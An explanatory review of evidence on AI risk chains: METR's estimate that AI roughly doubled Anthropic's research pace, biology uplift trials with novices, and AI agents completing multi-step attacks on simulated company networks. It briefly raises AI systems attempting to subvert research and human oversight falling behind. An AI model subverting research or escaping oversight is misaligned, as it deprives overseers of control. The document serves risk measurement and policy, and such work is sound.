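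Fast AI progress is not enough to show that this threshold has been reached. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows that AI can improve quickly without amplifying its own progress, and that this amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed some 15 employees and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Lorica points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

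The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers the uncertainty within only one analysis of the data, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall judgement was a factor of about two, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

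The result also depends partly on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and that the underlying pace didn't change. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to sustain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the data and found that they also fit a jump followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one. Distinguishing a jump from a faster pace matters for forecasts, because a jump from using a larger model need not happen again.

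METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. If the 80% estimate is right, most of the acceleration must have come from AI helping human researchers.

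*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that now includes a response to METR's findings, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar acceleration in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. That acceleration coincided with the first reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models had no such acceleration until late 2025, so Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. This rival explanation fits METR's view that other factors helped start the acceleration, but not its view that AI now accounts for most of it.

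Most of METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration are secret. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid giving competitors information that could speed up their work. The redacted material covers the links between faster researchers and better models, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The public evidence for an acceleration is fairly good, but readers have to trust METR for most of the case that AI caused it.

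That word deserves some weight, because METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence before. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed, based partly on its own tests of the model, but found the published evidence inadequate. The staff survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

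The next dispute was over Anthropic's August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further improvement (Benzinga, 2026). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in a private version of the report, but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The data are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording gave a misleading impression of precision.

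The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for the speed of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its review of Anthropic's risk report, thinks the company has already crossed this threshold. That review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), is more cautious. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

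### Evidence from other companies

If AI assistance is the main reason for Anthropic's acceleration, other companies with similar tools should eventually accelerate too. Google DeepMind found no such acceleration in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One Gemini model had scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

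A few weeks later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements need not conflict. If improvements are getting harder to find, a company may need increasing help from AI just to maintain its pace. The index is still better evidence about the rate of progress than a remark in an interview.

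OpenAI has published a different measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

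AI may not have caused this striking change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once, along with computing power it had not been able to use well before. If so, the loss would fall very quickly for a while and then return to a slower rate, whereas compounding help from AI should keep it falling fast. Results from a few more models should help to distinguish the two explanations.

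Lower loss is also only a step towards greater capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

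OpenAI's loss fell suddenly, but two broader indices of capability show no matching break. METR's researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Whatever the reason, a sevenfold change in one measure of progress left no visible change in the trend of the broader ones, so it does not show that AI progress has become seven times as fast.

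### Do the developer trials still matter?

Measuring AI progress is clearly a better way to tell whether it has accelerated than timing developers. METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed developers down, but even if that was true of its participants, it is very weak evidence against an acceleration at Anthropic a year later. Anthropic's researchers have much better models than the participants had, including some that nobody outside the company can use, and much of their work is on new experiments rather than old projects.

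Many people who followed this evidence closely underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The trials remain useful for finding the cause of progress, because a rising capability index can't show whether it came from faster researchers, a better training method or a larger model. A randomised trial can measure how much faster researchers work, and Cotra's analysis gives a rough idea of how large that effect would have to be.

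Cotra starts with a doubling of overall AI progress and works out how much faster algorithms would have to improve to produce it. Capability grows through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If algorithms used to provide half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If they used to provide two thirds, the required factor is 2.5. Cotra then allows for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it, and uses a range of 2 to 3.

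Better algorithms in turn come from labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and σ is 1, research output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to about 10, because the faster pace has already used up many of the easier improvements. Each researcher would then do ten days' work in a day. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

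The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers badly overestimated their gains in the 2025 trial and the calculation is very sensitive to σ. If σ were 0.5, with equal weights on labour and computing power, adding labour alone could not more than double research effort, so it would be hard to attribute a threefold improvement in algorithms to AI assistance. If METR is right about AI's role, its finding is therefore some evidence against a severe computing bottleneck. Conversely, confidence in such a bottleneck is a reason to doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration.

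Earlier claims of much smaller gains had already drawn doubt. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a claimed fourfold gain as the benefit of technical staff doing everything, including meetings, four times as fast, and considers a gain that large very unlikely.

A trial could test such claims directly. In METR's November pilot, people with Fable 5 were about 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. For Fable 5 to make people ten times as fast as they would be without AI, Opus 4.6 would have to make them five or six times as fast, and the pilot did not test whether it does. Anthropic could run such a trial on its own research with its internal models. The result would make METR's conclusion much easier for others to check without revealing the company's algorithms.

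### The remaining links to harm

Even if benchmark scores rise faster, several links remain between that and serious harm. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that most work in the economy requires. AI could speed up its own development for some time without a similar effect elsewhere. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how performance on them relates to broader real-world capability.

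The next link is whether safeguards and human oversight fall behind. Chan and colleagues describe an "oversight gap" between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen this gap by producing more code and experiments than people can check, or by leaving fewer researchers who understand the details. It could also narrow the gap, for example because AI agents leave detailed records of their work. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation and its effects.

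| Question | Some proposed measures |
|---|---|
| How far has AI taken over the research? | How researchers spend their time; how many researchers a company employs; how it divides its computing power; the share of its research spending that goes to capital |
| Is safety research speeding up as much as capability research? | Tests of AI on both kinds of research; staff surveys that compare safety teams with others; randomised trials |
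| Can people still oversee the work? | How much high-stakes decisions rely on AI; how often errors got past reviewers; attempts by AI systems to subvert the research; what AI systems have permission to do |

The measures are more informative together. For example, heavier use of AI in important decisions might be harmless if its work were getting more reliable, but would be worrying if defects were rising. Companies could share the most sensitive figures only with auditors or governments.

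METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. Even a completed check would have measured only the resources that go into safety research. Testing the link would require comparing how quickly safeguards improve with how quickly the models they are meant to control become more dangerous, and no company has published such a comparison.

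## Does AI help novices through laboratory work, step by step and as a whole?

Two studies tested the early links of the biological chain with many of the same 2025 models. In one, AI made novices about four times as accurate at biology problems on a computer. In the other, AI seemed to help with some laboratory tasks, but slightly fewer people completed the whole sequence with AI than without it.

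### Biology problems on a computer

Much of the concern about this chain began with test scores. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists scored 22% in their own specialities and the best AI models scored about 45%, according to *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, a summary of an interview with the researcher Richard Moulange.

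In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested what novices could do with a model's help on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills typically did one long problem each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Those working with AI could consult several models and compare their answers, while those working without it had internet search with its AI features turned off.

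Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the problem sets without AI, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

The study has clear weaknesses. Ten people did most kinds of task, some participants already had experience testing AI models, and everyone knew whether they had AI. The largest gain on any single problem set was only about fourfold, so the overall figure can't be a plain average of the gains, and the typical gain was probably smaller. But the effect is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

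The models often did better alone than the novices using them. Novices therefore lost some of the benefit before any laboratory work, because they asked the wrong questions or didn't use the best answers. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information, so safeguards were not the main obstacle.

### The laboratory trial

The main evidence on the next link comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The research non-profit Active Site ran the trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

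Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus that cannot replicate. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA. The laboratory had all the equipment and materials they needed, but nobody told them which to use or how.

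The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

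| Task | AI and internet | Internet alone | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

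Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all the core tasks. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The best evidence of a benefit is in cell culture. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, against 63% of those without, and this difference did reach significance. However, the researchers tested only for a benefit from AI, which makes significance easier to reach than testing for a difference in either direction, and they did not adjust for examining several tasks. The cell culture result is therefore a promising sign of uplift that another trial should check.

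Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five. They assumed that the effects of AI on different tasks were related, and allowed for some participants being more skilled than others. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But it is still useful for ruling out very large effects, since these data would be hard to reconcile with an AI model that made novices four times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task.

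### Why AI could help at most steps and not overall

The researchers divided the four tasks after the warm-up into smaller steps and counted how many people completed each step. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all but the final step of cloning. For each of the four tasks, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

The AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than the same result from 22 separate experiments. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so if more people in one group start, that group will tend to stay ahead for several steps even if AI gives no further help. In this trial, more people with AI did start the tasks. That is a real benefit, because a novice who never works out how to begin can't succeed, but it doesn't necessarily mean that more people will finish.

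AI also seems to have helped most with cell culture, which was already by far the easiest core task and the one where help mattered least to the final result. Only 16% of the AI group managed cloning, the hardest task, so no more than 16% could have completed all three, even if AI had enabled every participant to grow cells perfectly.

The simplest explanation, though, is chance. Only nine people in the whole trial finished, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8% against 6.6%. The interval for the main result includes both a three-quarters cut in the completion rate and a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size, with so few finishers, had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large uplift, but very little evidence about a moderate one.

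### Multiplying the success rates

The trial also allows a rare comparison between the product of separately measured success rates and the same people's success rate on the whole sequence. Active Site describes the probability of completing all the core tasks as the product of the probabilities of completing each one. But the product rule requires conditional probabilities, and the published rates are averages over everyone in a group.

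Multiplying those averages gives 0.688 × 0.156 × 0.182 = 2.0% for the AI group and 0.553 × 0.184 × 0.118 = 1.2% for the internet group. At those rates, two or three people in the whole trial would have finished, but nine did.

| | AI and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the three success rates | 2.0% (1.5 people) | 1.2% (0.9 people) |
| Product of cloning and virus production only | 2.8% (2.2 people) | 2.2% (1.7 people) |
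| People who completed all three | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

Part of the gap arises because the trial required participants to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. The success rate for virus production therefore already includes success at cell culture, and multiplying by the cell culture rate as well counts that step twice. Removing the double counting raises the expected number of finishers to about four (second row of the table).

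The remaining gap means that the same people tended to succeed at both cloning and virus production. In the internet group, 14 of 76 people (18%) managed cloning, compared with five of the nine who produced the virus. In the AI group, 16% managed cloning, compared with four of the 14 who produced the virus. Talent and persistence probably both contributed. Twenty-five participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and very few of them completed any core task, which by itself makes failures cluster in the same people. But among those who attended nearly every session, the completion rate for the whole sequence was still at least twice the simple product.

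So an analyst who had tested each task on a different group of novices and multiplied the success rates would have underestimated how many people could do all three, by a factor of about three with AI and five without it. The analyst would also have predicted that AI made completion about 1.6 times as likely. The observed completions don't support that prediction, but there are too few of them to refute it or to show whether AI changed how much the successes overlapped. The evidence for the underestimate is stronger, which is a concern for risk assessment because multiplying averages can make a dangerous sequence look harder than it is.

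### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most people who had made a prediction, including the researchers. To decide how many participants they needed, Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI. Their assumption that 53% would complete cell culture without AI was almost exactly right, but their assumptions of 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production were each more than three times the actual figure. They had also expected AI to help most with cloning, where it made no visible difference, and hardly at all with cell culture, where it seems to have helped most.

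In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known. The 77 included "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

| Median forecast of people completing all core tasks | Internet alone | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
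| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The samples are small, so this is weak evidence that virologists in general are worse at such forecasts, but better evidence that a risk model shouldn't rely on a few specialists' estimates of what novices can do.

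Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing the result of the trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, but this could be partly because they had seen one another's forecasts by then.

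A small change seems reasonable in this case because the outbreak question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, so novices using AI account for only part of that risk. The respondents would not have reacted strongly to the opposite result either. If a future trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, their median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

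### Would newer models make a difference?

The trial's models are now out of date, since most participants used models released by June 2025 and GPT-5 arrived only in the later weeks. But the models' age can't explain why the laboratory result was so much weaker than the result on a computer, because Zhang and colleagues used similarly old models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4) in their computer study. Their interval for the effect of AI starts at 2.63, almost exactly where the pooled laboratory interval ends. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the benefit on a computer did not carry over to the laboratory.

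The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing or by watching others. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Novices also struggle to recognise bad advice, whereas experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues point out that experts also write the benchmark questions, in technical language a beginner would not use. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

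A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), suggests that bad advice was a bigger problem than the original results had indicated. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans worked with researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND to study the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. The original paper had recorded 56 people with AI as requesting the right materials for the cloning task, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked. Because only 12 of the 56 succeeded, the original count had made it look as though most had failed at the hands-on work.

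If 12 of 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%, about twice the 21% that the original figures implied. That rate is probably too high for novices in general, since people who chose the right materials may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the finding changes the expected effect of better models, because choosing the wrong materials is a mistake in reasoning, which newer AI can fix without anyone becoming more skilled with their hands. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

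Newer models still have trouble with some of the judgement that laboratory work requires. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects up to a point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, but the best of them, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria for the right decision. A one-sentence hint often showed that the model had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. The test has only 20 tasks, none of which involves a novice, and comes from a company that works on such agents. Following an established protocol also requires fewer such decisions than original research does.

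Benchmarks are becoming more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments. Older tests often use clean images chosen for scientific papers, which can lack the ambiguity of real results. A model that does well on the new tasks would be more useful to a novice whose experiment has failed, but the novice would still have to notice the failure and show the model the right evidence.

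Professional scientists report a similar gap between desk work and laboratory work. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Inexperience therefore can't fully explain the gap, although professionals start with much more skill and may have less to gain from AI in the laboratory.

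### Did the participants use AI badly?

Some participants in the AI group could certainly have used the model better. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a cell culture or an unfamiliar machine might have helped the model to diagnose a problem. Participants' use of AI over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of words that models process.

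However, people who used AI more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. This weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because the estimate was imprecise and people who struggled may have asked for more help. Zhang and colleagues also found that models often did better alone, which suggests that skilled users could have got more out of them.

METR describes trials like this one as measuring the combined effect of what a model can do and how well people use it. An estimate of how much AI helped an ordinary beginner in 2025 should therefore include the effect of poor use. But the trial may underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve after months of practice, because its participants were paid by the hour, could not practise outside the sessions, and had less reason than an attacker to care about the result.

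### Experts and the rest of the chain

Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to test. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they may get dangerous help from AI long before beginners do. If so, waiting for novices to succeed in a trial would give a very late warning. Some past attackers had scientific training, including members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents let experts test and improve far more designs than before, so AI may increase the harm experts can cause as well as the number of people able to cause harm.

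The usual reply is that novices vastly outnumber experts. If there are a thousand times as many novices, and both groups are equally likely to want to attack, novices pose as much risk as experts even if each is a thousand times less likely to succeed. Both concerns seem right, and they call for different trials. The laboratory trial found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but it provides little evidence about experts because nearly all its participants had very little experience.

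Most evidence on experts comes from AI companies' tests of written plans. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the result as at most a mild gain in accuracy, too small to be statistically significant. The experts gained more than the students. In 2026, Anthropic found a much clearer effect with its Mythos Preview model. Biologists with PhDs who wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

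Companies have tested novices in the same way. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's early trials had only about eight to ten participants, but AI notably helped them plan how to acquire a biological weapon. This result contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Trials this small are a weak basis for estimating the size of an effect, but they are a more defensible reason for precaution, because unnecessary safeguards are much easier to reverse than an attack.

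*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study that Amazon ran. People with a little scientific education wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had AI from the start, another never had it, and a third wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI the next day. This let the researchers separate AI's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. Specialists then judged each stage of the plans, from obtaining materials to carrying out the attack, without knowing which group had written them.

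Some of the AI's instructions were as good as an expert teacher's, but the study confirmed a material benefit only for radiological plans, so good instructions did not reliably produce better biological plans. Gupta and colleagues also describe an earlier RAND exercise in which 15 teams planned biological attacks. Access to AI models from the summer of 2023 made no significant difference to how viable their plans were.

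These studies partly answer the complaint that the laboratory trial left out most of the chain. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, so participants never had to acquire them. They also worked on the core tasks separately, without having to use their own product from one task in the next, so even completing all three was not an end-to-end test. The trial could not test whether someone who wanted to cause mass death would persist for months, avoid detection and release a working weapon. Planning studies cover more of these links, but they only provide judgements about what would happen. Specialists can find a fatal error in a plan much more reliably than they can confirm that a plan without obvious errors would work.

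The laboratory result is still informative about one link that a novice attacker would find difficult to avoid. About one beginner in 15 completed all three core tasks within eight weeks with the internet but no AI. The virus was easier to make than many dangerous ones, but the result shows that a lack of laboratory experience is not an absolute barrier.

### The cost of a clearer answer

A trial that could detect a moderate effect on the whole sequence would need many more people. Suppose 6.6% of novices finish without AI, and the researchers want a 90% chance of detecting an effect, using the same kind of test as Hong and colleagues. They would need about 350 people in each group if AI doubles the completion rate, and about 1,800 if it raises the rate by a factor of 1.4. Detecting a rise of 15 percentage points, which METR gives as an example of a larger uplift that would matter for policy,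 would take only about 90 people in each group, not many more than took part in 2025.

Repeating the trial at roughly its present size is therefore more worthwhile than its null result might suggest. A repeat would probably miss a moderate benefit again, but it could detect a change large enough to alter policy. Recording how far each participant gets, or allowing more time so that more of them finish, would make the trial more sensitive without enlarging it.

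The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, $2.9 million, so a laboratory trial is not unusually expensive. Benchmarks are easier to reuse, but they are much less useful for ruling out danger once models outscore experts. METR thinks a shortage of people who can organise laboratory trials is a bigger obstacle than money. Trials with experts as participants would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

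Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too little time for an eight-week trial. METR therefore proposes running a trial about every six months, with several models in each, and using the results to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. If a trial found a danger after release, the company could tighten the model's safeguards. A model whose weights will be public would need its trial before release, because people who have downloaded it can keep using it without the new safeguards.

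## Do tests of single hacking skills predict success in whole attacks?

Evidence about whole sequences of steps is much better for the cyber chain than for the biological one, because researchers can safely let AI models attack simulated networks. Scores on separate hacking skills have generally ranked models correctly, but they have been poor predictors of how often a model completes an attack, with predictions sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

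### From puzzles to simulated networks

A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", which makes success easy to score. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts these tasks by difficulty, from beginner to expert. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

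Even an expert task tests only a few skills in isolation. A real intrusion can involve dozens of steps on many machines over hours or weeks, and the attacker has to keep track of what each step turned up. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and concluded that existing tests focused on exploiting software flaws and gave too little attention to other phases, such as avoiding detection and keeping access. They wrote 50 challenges that covered more of an attack. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of them but none of the hardest, and the researchers judged it incapable of a complete attack.

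AISI built cyber ranges to test the steps together. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network and divides an attack into 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network, and no defenders respond.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. In July, British and American government testers tried an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a 32-step network. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) then concluded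 that the ability to break into weakly defended companies was no longer confined to a few closed models.

The April version of Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower. The range is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come first, so the result showed almost nothing about its industrial skills. An end-to-end test can therefore leave a late link untested when the model fails at an earlier one. The later version of Mythos Preview finished the range three times in ten.

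### The arithmetic of a long attack

By the product rule for chains, a small change in the success rate of each step can greatly change the success rate of the whole attack. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard, that each succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, and that a run ends at its first failure. The probability of finishing is then p³². If a model finishes three runs in ten, p must be 0.3 to the power 1/32, or about 96.3%. Raising p by about two percentage points, to 98.4%, would double the completion rate to six in ten.

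The same assumptions give the average number of steps completed. A run gets through at least k steps with probability pᵏ, so the average is

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p)

| Success per step | Average steps completed | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 96.3% | 18 | 30% |
| 98.4% | 25 | 60% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

A model whose success rate per step rises from 80% to 90% has halved its failure rate, but it still completes only 3% of attacks. Halving the failure rate again, to 5%, raises completions to 19%. Steady progress in individual skills can therefore look like a sudden jump to anyone who counts only completed attacks. Testers can detect that progress much earlier by tracking the average number of steps completed.

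Mythos Preview's results don't quite fit this simple model. The model predicts that a system that finishes 30% of its runs will complete an average of 18 steps, but AISI observed an average of 22. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the seven incomplete runs averaged about 18 steps each, whereas the model predicts about 12. The failures seem to have come late, as they would if the early steps were easy and a later part of the attack was hard.

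For example, an AI system might always complete the first 18 steps, get past the 19th 30% of the time, and then always finish. It would also complete 30% of its runs, and it would average 22 steps. Getting better at the other 31 steps wouldn't raise its completion rate, but one new skill could raise it to 100%. Opus 4.6 may also have met a hard step late in the attack, because it averaged 16 steps but finished none of its ten runs. If every step were equally hard, a model with that average should finish about one run in five.

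Neither hint is strong, because luck can greatly affect the results of ten runs. If all steps were equally hard and Mythos Preview's true completion rate was 46%, it would average 22 steps per run, but it would still finish three or fewer runs out of ten about a quarter of the time. The rise from three completions to six could also easily be partly luck. The 96.3% figure is at best a rough measure of how often the agent eventually gets past a step, because in a real run it can retry after a failure until its budget runs out.

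### Why single-task scores mislead

Mythos Preview completed the range in three out of ten attempts. Treating the range as 32 expert tasks in a row, each with the model's 73% success rate on such tasks, would have predicted a completion rate of 0.73³², or about one in 24,000. Most steps in the range must be easier for the model than an expert task, and the model can also retry the ones it fails. As in the laboratory trial with novices, multiplying average success rates made the sequence look much harder than it was.

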